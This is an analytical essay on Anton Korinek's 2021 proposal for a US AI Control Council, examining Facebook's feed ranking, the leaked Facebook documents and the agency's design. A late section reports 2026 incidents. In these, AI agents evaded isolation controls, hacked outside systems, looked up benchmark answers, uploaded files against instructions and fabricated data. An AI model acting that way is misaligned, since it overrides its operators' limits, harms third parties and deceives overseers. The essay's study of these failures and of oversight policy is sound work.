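# Anton Korinek's 2021 proposal for a US federal agency to regulate advanced AI

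## The 2021 article and the Facebook documents behind it

*Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* is an article by the economist Anton Korinek that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published on 8 December 2021. Korinek argued that people risk losing control of advanced AI systems, and that internal Facebook documents made public a few months earlier showed this already happening on a small scale. He divided the problem into a technical part (getting a system to do what its operator wants) and a social part (getting it to respect everyone else's interests). He proposed a new federal agency, the AI Control Council, to work on both.

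Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He started out studying financial crises and switched to the economics of AI in 2015, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He was the David M. Rubenstein Fellow at Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets when he interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu for Brookings' *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence*. Since the 2021 Brookings article, he has moved much closer to the industry that his agency would oversee. By June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had named him to a ten-member council of economic advisers, according to Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (2025). He later joined the company's economic research team, on leave from Virginia according to Anthropic, and in September 2026 Cole described him as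 heading its research on transformative AI.

### The control problem

Korinek uses the term "AI control problem" for the difficulty of keeping AI systems in line with human interests as they become more capable. His explanation borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering about steering systems toward desired outcomes. A system told to optimize one thing will sacrifice the other things you care about, because its instructions give them no value. His example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The god granted the wish exactly, and Midas turned his food and his daughter to gold because he had not excluded them.

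The damage from an incomplete goal depends on how powerful the system pursuing it is. A weak optimizer can't change the world much, so the omissions hardly matter. The same omissions do more harm as systems get better at reaching their objectives and people hand them more decisions.

Korinek slightly overstates the principle when he writes that optimizing a single objective comes at the expense of all the others, because pursuing one goal sometimes advances another. A feed that maximizes engagement might also make a few people less lonely, if keeping up with friends is what makes them click. A safer claim is that goals left out of the objective have no protection when they conflict with it. Whether this describes Facebook's feed depends on what the feed was optimizing.

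### From user data to a ranked feed

Facebook (2021) described in some detail on its engineering blog how its software selects posts. When a user opens the app, the software first collects as candidates all the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared with that user since the last login. It adds older posts the user never saw, and posts that have since started a conversation among the user's friends. On average that comes to more than 1,000 posts per user per day, for over two billion users. The software checks which "integrity" measures (Facebook's term for its defences against harmful content) apply to each post, and a lightweight model cuts the list to about 500.

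Neural networks do most of the personal ranking on those 500. For each post they estimate several probabilities: that this user will like it, comment on it, share it, and so on. They work from thousands of signals, such as the type of post and how often the user interacts with its author. The system then folds the predictions into one score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted chance of one action, and each w is that action's weight. The system sorts the posts by V, and a last pass adds variety so that the user doesn't get one video after another.

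Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts, even when the user and the predictions stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a photo of a friend's dog has a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, while a political rant has a 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, the photo scores higher, 0.32 to 0.18. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, the rant scores higher, 0.90 to 0.50.

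Formally, the system had one objective. Facebook's engineers call the procedure "single-objective optimization" because it combines all the predictions into V. But they also say they surveyed users about which posts were worth their time and used the answers to decide how to combine the predictions. Korinek's phrase "maximizing user engagement" oversimplifies this. A better criticism is that V gave little or no weight to effects that clicks and surveys don't measure, including effects on people other than the user.

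### The 12 trillion parameters

Korinek adds that Facebook's recommendation model has some 12 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which he says made it the largest artificial neural network in the world. He cites this as a sign of how hard such systems are becoming to control. The figure is accurate, but it is less impressive than it sounds because of what it counts.

*Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic design. A small neural network processes the inputs that are quantities. Other inputs are categories, such as who the user is or which page posted the item. Categories have no natural numerical value, so the model keeps large tables with one row per category, and each row is a list of learned numbers called an embedding. To make a prediction, the model looks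 up the relevant rows, multiplies them in pairs, and runs the results through a second small network, which outputs a probability.

Almost all the parameters are in the tables. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021) reports that a typical model has more than 100 billion parameters in its tables and only tens of millions in its dense layers, where the computation happens. The 12-trillion figure comes from *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021), which calls the system model-F. Model-F has a few tables of about 10 billion rows and 256 columns. Each holds about 2.56 trillion numbers, so about five of them account for the total. If the model's seven dense layers are each around 490 units wide, as the paper's average suggests, they hold fewer than two million parameters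 combined.

Each prediction uses only a small part of this, on average 20 rows per table, so model-F needs just 5 million arithmetic operations per example. Another model in the same paper has 793 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many, but needs 638 million operations, well over a hundred times more. GPT-3, the best-known language model in 2021, used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token (roughly, every word-piece) it processed, which took about 350 billion operations. Model-F therefore has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs only about one 70,000th of the computation per step.

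A second problem is that Mudigere and colleagues don't say that model-F ranks the news feed. They say only that Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, uses models of this kind for the feed and other services. Korinek's worry about opacity doesn't depend on the figure, since nobody can read a meaning off 256 learned numbers. But he also suggests network size as one test of which systems his Council should oversee, and such a test could rank a giant lookup table above GPT-3.

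### What the Facebook Files contained

The Facebook Files are the Wall Street Journal's 2021 series on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Korinek drew four main examples from the series: Instagram and teenage girls' body image, a 2018 change to the feed, criminal use of the platform abroad, and a failed vaccine campaign. The evidence for these examples varies a lot.

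The best-known claim in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) is a quotation from an internal 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure came from a survey in which Instagram's researchers asked users aged 13 and up whether they had gone through various hard experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Only people who reported a problem could answer a follow-up question about whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Facebook says in its notes to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over six countries, answered the body-image follow-up.

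The "one in three" figure refers to a third of the girls who already had body-image problems. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

On the day of the story, Instagram's head of public policy, Newton (2021), responded in *Using research to improve your experience* that "we stand by this research". Twelve days later, Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), put much more emphasis on its weaknesses in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers, and none of it measured cause and effect. Among girls with body-image problems, 22% said that Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% saw no difference. On the other 11 issues on the slide, more of the affected girls reported improvement than harm. For sadness, 57% reported improvement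 and 9% reported harm.

The Journal had also reported that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. NPR pointed out in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) that those percentages represented 16 people out of more than 2,500.

Much of this is fair, but if teenagers' impressions can't show that Instagram hurts them, the 57% can't show that it helps them either. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say yes if you ask whether social media harms them, while studies that use objective measures find little or no connection. Facebook also had larger samples. Wells and colleagues describe surveys of tens of thousands of people in 2021, which the company matched to its own records of what those users saw and for how long. *Research on Instagram and teens*, from the campaign group Fairplay, lists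 one with 50,590 respondents in ten countries.

Korinek wrote that Facebook knew from this research that Instagram use was "associated with serious increases" in body-image problems, and did too little about it. The first claim goes further than the 2019 survey supports, but the second is better supported. Facebook tested hiding "like" counts and found no change in overall well-being. In May 2021 it introduced the feature as an option anyway, after executives had argued to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that it would look good, according to documents that Wells and colleagues reviewed.

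The 2018 change fits Korinek's theory more closely because Facebook altered the ranking itself. To encourage more "meaningful social interactions", it favoured posts from friends and family over posts from businesses and the media. Facebook's own researchers then found that the feed was becoming "an angrier place", as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* recounts, and that publishers and political parties were turning their posts toward outrage because it drew comments. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying. It got 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, and the formula above counted these as comments too.

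In a statement reproduced by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone answered that the world's divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He had a point about the larger claim. Staff worries about "long term effects on democracy" aren't enough to support Korinek's line about echo chambers.

The remaining examples have less to do with optimization. Drug cartels and human traffickers did business on Facebook outside the United States, and the company's efforts to stop them fell short. That looks like a failure to police users, which could also happen on a site that doesn't rank posts. In March 2021 Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but Facebook became a source of rampant misinformation about them. Korinek quotes the Journal's conclusion that the chief executive "couldn't steer the platform as he wanted".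 This is his best example of an operator who failed to get what he asked for, though users wrote the misinformation.

### What later studies found

Better evidence appeared after the article, and the best of it on mental health concerns Facebook as a whole. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) takes advantage of Facebook's opening to American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006. It compares students' answers to a national health survey before and after Facebook reached their college, using colleges that didn't yet have access as the comparison group. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job, and the paper's evidence suggests that unfavourable social comparison was the reason. This supports the general account in the Instagram slides but not the claim about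 AI, because Facebook reached these colleges before it launched the News Feed in September 2006, and no recommendation model was involved in the students' comparisons.

Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, instead paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who stopped for only one week, their reported emotional state improved slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An exploratory breakdown suggested that the Instagram result was driven by women under 25, roughly the group where the problem appeared in the leaked slides. These results, too, are effects of the whole app.

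To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only the order of the posts. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 election. For three months, the researchers gave some of these users a feed with the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm was good at holding attention. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

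Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found some effects on political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Volunteers who saw more of these posts felt colder toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt warmer by about the same amount. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts it had led them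 to. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

That asymmetry is a reason not to read too much into the 2023 null result, since everyone in that study had already spent years with the algorithm. All the feed experiments are also limited because they change what some users see while publishers and politicians keep writing for everyone else's ranked feed. Facebook's researchers thought the 2018 change had altered what publishers and politicians chose to write, and an experiment on a few thousand readers can't detect that.

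## From social media harms to advanced AI: the argument tested

Even if the worst reading of the Facebook evidence is right and the ranked feed made people angrier and less happy, it is still unclear whether Facebook lost control of its software or just chose a profitable setting. Korinek treats these as different problems, and his case for regulating advanced AI depends on which one the Facebook documents show.

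### Direct and social control

In the Brookings article, Korinek calls the technical part of the problem direct control and the social part social control. Social control is chiefly about externalities, meaning costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines the same pair more carefully, as direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

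Direct alignment requires the operator to identify the right goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and it can fail at any of these steps. Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure to convey the goal with Tim, who tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon" and wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. They illustrate a failure of action with Ted, who wants an unbiased résumé screener and leaves race out of the training data, but the system still picks up the bias from names, addresses and schools. Ted's case could also be seen as a failure to convey the goal, since he only removed race from the data. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps are hard to separate in practice.

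Social alignment has the same three steps, but identifying the goal is much harder because it must reflect everyone's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some reasonable-looking conditions, no method short of dictatorship always turns individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on whether B is better than C. They count a system as socially aligned if it doesn't contradict the rankings on which people broadly agree. This definition doesn't resolve contested questions, such as how much political argument belongs in a news feed.

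Korinek's "control" is also broader than what researchers now call AI control, the technical field of designing monitoring and restrictions to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to get around them. Such work would help with direct control, but it doesn't address whether the company's aims are good.

### Two feeds

A small example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. A company can run one of two feeds:

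| | Gain to the company | Cost to others | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Feed B | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The company picks A because 10 is more than 8, although society as a whole does better with B. If the government charges the company more than 2 for running A, A earns less than 8 and the company switches, even if the charge doesn't equal the harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm from either feed, it compares 4 with 7, which is the comparison society would make. Economists call this internalizing the externality.

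Better engineering alone would not change the company's choice, because the software already does what the company wants. Better engineering could even make things worse. If engineers improve feed A so that it earns 12 and does 9 units of harm to others, the company will prefer it even more, but the net benefit to society will fall to 3.

The example subtracts one person's loss from another's gain, which assumes that a unit of gain or loss matters equally to everybody. Korinek and Balwit mention a rival rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that considers only whoever ends up worst off. If everyone starts out equal, and A's harm is spread over millions of people while B's falls on one teenager, A is better under that rule. The example also assumes that a regulator knows which feed does more harm. Years of experiments haven't established that for Facebook's feeds.

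### Sorting the cases

Korinek's list of direct failures includes an Amazon résumé screener that was biased against women, a Google photo tool that labelled Black men as gorillas, and a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive tweets. Presumably none of these companies wanted these results. The screener also harmed women who applied for jobs, so it was a failure of social control too. Better engineering of the screener would have helped everyone, which was not true of the two feeds.

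He puts Facebook's vaccine campaign on the same list. But he doesn't say whether anyone changed the ranking formula to match Zuckerberg's goal of promoting vaccines. If nobody did, the failure was in conveying the goal, and the software may have kept doing what its engineers had set it to do.

He classes most of Facebook's other problems as social because Zuckerberg seems to have put engagement and profit ahead of the common good. The word "externality" fits some of these awkwardly. Strictly speaking, an externality falls on someone outside the transaction, and a teenager who feels worse after using Instagram is a user of the product. But social alignment covers everyone affected, including her.

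The 2018 feed change, which was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions" but rewarded outrage, is the hard case to classify. Korinek and Balwit tell two versions of a very similar story. In both, a developer called Mark builds the same recommendation model to maximize engagement, and it causes the same harm by increasing political polarization. In one version Mark finds out and carries on, which makes it a social failure. In the other he is dismayed, and it is a direct failure because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

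If Facebook wanted meaningful conversation, rewarding comments was a poor way to convey that, and the company lost some direct control. If it mainly wanted more activity, the change worked. Its goal may also have changed over time. The anger could have surprised the company at first, but once its own researchers had reported it, whatever the company left in place was a choice. The researchers and executives may also have wanted different things all along. An outsider who sees only the feed can't tell which of these explanations is right, which is a good reason to care about internal documents.

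### The argument, premise by premise

Korinek doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system that optimizes a single objective has side effects on whatever the objective leaves out.
2. The side effects grow as the system becomes more capable.
3. Markets reward companies for pursuing narrow objectives.
4. Advanced systems are opaque, so people usually discover failures after the fact.
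5. Correcting the system afterwards can't undo grave harm.
6. So oversight has to come before the harm.

**Side effects.** Few real systems have just one objective. Facebook's formula, for example, drew on surveys as well as clicks. Adding missing concerns to the formula reduces the problem, but somebody has to think of each one in advance, and the dismayed Mark had not thought about politics at all.

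**Capability.** More capable systems can also understand people better. In 2022 Korinek and Balwit expected that AI systems would probably be unable to use common sense to resolve ambiguities. Today's assistants would mostly know not to call Tim's boss at 11 p.m. But they can also do much more when they go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that work for long periods can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company also grow with capability. So harm grows with capability unless understanding and safeguards improve fast enough to offset it, which is a weaker claim than Korinek's but still worrying.

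**Markets.** Companies also lose money when their products misbehave. Fortune (2026) observed that after years of racing to release models, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, just as both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. That is evidence against the premise. However, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. The article added that this could put the two companies on different release schedules.

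Reputation probably works better against failures of direct control than against failures of social control. A hacked company can complain loudly and make the developer look incompetent, but when the electorate becomes slightly angrier, no one has a clear individual loss to complain about.

**Opacity.** Korinek says that engineers can sometimes explain one decision by a neural network but can't foresee all its decisions. This opacity had little to do with the delay at Facebook. The company's own researchers found many of the problems with ordinary surveys, but the public didn't learn of them until a leak. Testing also catches some failures in time. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that had not met its safety threshold. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that tests can't reveal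 everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's added that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how a group of them will behave.

OpenAI had already reported in July that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Even when a company finds a failure, the public may not hear about it until much later. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that the earliest of the six dated from the previous October.

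Most failures can be corrected afterwards, and people learn from them. After the July failures, OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. Korinek replies that some harms can't be undone. If a social network contributes to riots and deaths, fixing the ranking won't bring anyone back. Even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a lot of precaution, but policy should depend on how likely AI failures are to be that bad, and he never estimates this.

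The call for oversight before release is in tension with the premise that advanced AI is opaque. If nobody can foresee what an advanced system will do, a regulator can't either, and a study done before release could miss the same failures the company missed. The best answer is that much advance oversight doesn't require foresight. A regulator can require isolated test environments, gradual release and a working off switch without knowing what will go wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, partly supports this position, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward and penalty). Whether a new federal agency should enforce that requirement is a separate question.

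### From a news feed to an agent

The weakest step in the argument is the one from Facebook to more advanced systems. At the end of the Brookings article, Korinek asks how we can hope to deal with control problems once AI is ten times more powerful if we can't deal with the ones we have now. This is persuasive if the later problems are bigger versions of the present ones, but in some ways they are a different kind of problem.

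A recommendation model scores posts and can do little else. It doesn't make plans or open network connections, and it doesn't resist if Facebook's engineers change its weights or switch it off. Korinek and Balwit's definition of "agent" includes it, because they count anything usefully described as pursuing a goal. But people who fear losing control of AI mostly have in mind a system that takes actions its operators never allowed for.

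Korinek also calls Facebook's model one of a growing number of "narrow superintelligences", systems that outperform humans at one kind of task. Another of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its moves are hard for humans to check, but that doesn't make the program hard to turn off. Korinek writes that a creator may lose control of AI's *output*, which is much milder than losing control of the AI.

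A more serious difficulty is that much of the Facebook evidence shows a company making a choice. If Zuckerberg put engagement first and the feed delivered engagement, then Facebook had rather good direct control over its software. Evidence that the company chose the harm therefore weakens the case that the software escaped anyone's control. Only the vaccine campaign and one reading of the 2018 change remain as possible examples of lost control, and neither involves software that got around a restriction.

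The step from social media to advanced AI works much better for social control than for direct control. The numbers in the two-feed example don't depend on the kind of system, and a company that ignores the harm from a ranked feed has the same reason to ignore the harm from an autonomous agent. Korinek's rhetorical question also has some force here. If the public needs a leak to find out what a company knows about its news feed, there is no obvious reason to expect better with a more powerful system that is harder to understand. But Korinek needed different evidence for direct control of advanced AI, and he had very little of it in 2021.

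### The 2026 incidents

Much better evidence arrived in July 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

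Another failure followed on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training had to identify facts about a particular person using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to query other search engines directly, but the requests failed. It then inferred that the question might come from a known benchmark and searched the benchmark's data for the answer. It also found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, it resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off during frontier training.

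This was a failure of direct control, since OpenAI wanted the agent to stay offline. It also doesn't fit the story of King Midas, who forgot to mention the things he cared about, because OpenAI had not forgotten. In a published report covered by IANS, the company said the reward signal had correctly penalized the behaviour. The goal was right and the training at least partly conveyed it, but the agent still acted against it.

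Training penalizes an action only after the model has taken it, so a half-trained model may do things that a finished one would have learned to avoid. This makes the incident weaker evidence about finished models, but it also makes training dangerous if the model can reach the outside world. A safety review just before release would come too late to prevent harm during training.

Many security experts, however, say basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September escape to a configuration error. Axios reported that a misconfigured test environment also gave Anthropic's models internet access in one case. Another let a Meta model hack a third party's system, according to a news report in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens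 controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were "a combination" of weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

Chen's answer seems right. A hole in the network explains how an agent got out, but not why it looked for one. Facebook's recommendation model would keep scoring posts if it were connected to the open internet. Some of the incidents also involved no hole. Fried and Sabin describe agents that uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files, and a model that made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

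"Basic controls" are also harder to get right when the AI system they contain is good at finding gaps. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI closed some connections between its training environments and the internet but kept others for services such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, 华尔街见闻 reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly combines training models to behave well with isolation, blocking and monitoring.

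These failures also harmed outsiders. 华尔街见闻 reported that OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents. A charge like the one in the two-feed example might therefore also improve direct control, because a company that pays for its agents' break-ins has more reason to prevent them.

None of this amounts to the permanent loss of control that Korinek raises in his opening paragraph. OpenAI could still stop the September run, and it decided not to resume training that model. The Hugging Face breach exposed only limited private data. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites did not appear to have disclosed anything nonpublic. But most of these details come from OpenAI's own investigations, and OpenAI itself decided when to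 pause and when it was safe to restart.

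## The AI Control Council: duties, powers and limits

In his Brookings article, Korinek gives his proposed agency, the AI Control Council, one duty for each half of the control problem. To improve direct control, the council would steer money and other resources into research. To improve social control, it would oversee the use of AI across the US economy and regulate it where necessary.

### Two duties and four powers

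The case for the research duty is a standard public goods argument. Everyone gains from a better way to control AI systems, but whoever pays for the research gets only part of the benefit, so companies will do too little of it. Yet the companies have the most powerful computers, the most advanced systems and most of the researchers. A research budget alone wouldn't fix this, because the Council's researchers would need access to the most advanced systems to study how to control them. Korinek doesn't say how they would get that access.

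For the oversight duty, he gives the Council four powers:

1. Monitor AI development and decide which types of system the Council oversees.
2. Require impact assessments of those systems, choose what companies must report on, and carry out audits and experiments.
3. Curb the risks and abuses that the assessments reveal, and enforce the remedies.
4. Publish the lessons.

The assessments would vary with the system. Korinek would ask a social network about content moderation, fairness, its users' mental health and its effect on democratic debate. He would ask the makers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, whether someone could abuse it to create new pathogens. The makers of GPT-3 would have to look at misinformation and the manipulation of consumers. He wants the lessons made public so that other developers don't repeat the mistakes and customers, workers and investors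 can avoid careless companies. Publication is sensible for a news feed, but a full account of how to abuse AlphaFold would also help anyone who wanted to do so, and the article makes no exception for dangerous findings.

The power to run experiments may be the most useful on the list. A Council could have ordered Facebook to change the ranking for a random group of teenagers and then compared them with the rest, instead of arguing over a small survey of Instagram users. The researchers who ran the 2020 election experiments needed Meta's cooperation to make this kind of change.

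An experiment of this kind requires a system that people are already using, which is hard to reconcile with Korinek's aim of a "more pre-emptive approach". His introduction complains that existing regulation leaves gaps and mostly acts after the fact, but the rest of the article barely develops either complaint. Korinek never examines what existing agencies can and can't do about Facebook, and he doesn't say that a company must finish its impact assessment before it releases a system.

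### Where another agency already regulates

Korinek explains the division of labour through three cases. If a self-driving car crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is in charge and the Council lends its expertise. If a social network's recommendations harm teenagers' mental health, he says no existing regulation covers the effect, so the Council acts itself. In the third case, a social network shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to lower their mood and thereby the stock market, and it profits in a way that the rules on market manipulation don't cover. Because that problem spans more than one domain, the Council investigates alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission.

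Korinek's Council would avoid a lot of trouble by leaving most of the agencies that already oversee AI where they are. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that a single AI regulator would have to coordinate with many agencies or absorb parts of them. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring software. Guha and colleagues don't expect much from such a reorganization, and cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' reorganizations to fad diets.

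But some gaps are in fields that already have a regulator. Alex Engler gives two examples in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can't directly enforce anti-discrimination law against a vendor that develops and sells a discriminatory hiring system, and vendors of algorithmic credit scores fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. These are better examples of regulatory gaps than any in Korinek's article. Under Korinek's rule, the Council might only be able to advise on them, and advice can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted. Korinek also doesn't say who decides whether an effect is new, or what happens when an existing agency could act but doesn't.

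### Which systems would count

Korinek suggests that the Council choose its systems by the size of the neural network, the amount of compute, and reach. Reach includes both how many people a system interacts with and how wide-ranging its effects might be. The tests disagree about his own three examples:

| | Facebook's recommender | AlphaFold | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 trillion | About 93 million | 175 billion |
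| Training compute | Less than GPT-3 | Less than GPT-3 | The most |
| People it deals with directly | Over two billion | Mostly researchers | OpenAI's customers and their users |
| Harms Korinek wants assessed | Mental health, damage to democratic debate | New pathogens | Manipulation, misinformation |

Facebook's recommender is far larger than GPT-3, if Korinek is right that the 12-trillion-parameter model ranks the feed, but GPT-3 used more computation in training. The recommender does about 70,000 times less computation per example than GPT-3 does per token. GPT-3 trained on some 300 billion tokens, so the recommender would need about 21 quadrillion examples to match it. Reaching that number would take nearly 29 years even if the recommender trained on every post that Facebook considers showing to anyone, at 1,000 posts a day for each of two billion users.

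The recommender again has the widest reach by number of users, and AlphaFold has the narrowest. But AlphaFold might rank first if reach is measured by possible effects, since a new pathogen made with its help could kill people who have never heard of the program.

The Council would therefore have to decide whether a system must meet every test to be covered or just one. Requiring all of them would probably exclude AlphaFold, but if one is enough, the Council may spend its time on giant lookup tables that nobody is worried about. Thresholds also go out of date. Guha and colleagues note that better algorithms let small models match larger ones, and that developers can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. Companies also design products to stay under thresholds, as Nvidia did when it responded to US export controls by making a slower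 chip that fell below the limit. Reach is an equally unreliable test, because OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

Korinek's proposal lets the Council add any other criteria it thinks appropriate, and the Council would probably need to. A test based on what a system can do and how much harm it could cause would cover AlphaFold. Such a test would also rely much more on the Council's judgment, and companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the rules applied to them.

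### What a statute would still have to settle

Korinek doesn't say who would appoint the Council's members or who could remove them. He gives no budget or penalties, and he doesn't mention court review or whether the Council's rules would override state law. Some of these omissions are normal for a short policy article.

More seriously, Korinek doesn't specify whether a company would need the Council's approval before releasing a system. The power to "curtail" risks could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. If approval is required, the Council is a licensing body, as the FDA is for drugs; otherwise, it is more like a restaurant inspector, checking systems already in use. Requiring approval could stop a dangerous release but would delay many harmless ones, and an argument for one kind of agency doesn't necessarily justify the other.

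### The aviation and nuclear precedents

Korinek argues that the United States habitually sets up expert agencies when a new technology brings new hazards. He says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board were created at the onset of the age of aviation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the onset of the nuclear age. In fact, they were created decades later: the FAA in 1958, the safety board in 1967 and the NRC in 1975.

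Federal regulation of civil aviation began before the FAA existed. According to the FAA, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and a new Aeronautics Branch inside the Commerce Department took on the work. The first federal regulator of civil aviation was therefore a branch of an existing department, and it came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. *FAA History* records a Civil Aeronautics Authority in 1938, which became the Civil Aeronautics Administration two years later. This history is at least as good a precedent for building on existing agencies as for creating a new one.

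The aviation industry itself pressed for the 1926 Act, and this part of the history supports Korinek's case. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, industry leaders thought the airplane couldn't reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Korinek similarly expects well-designed oversight to speed up AI by making the rules predictable and preventing a race to the bottom.

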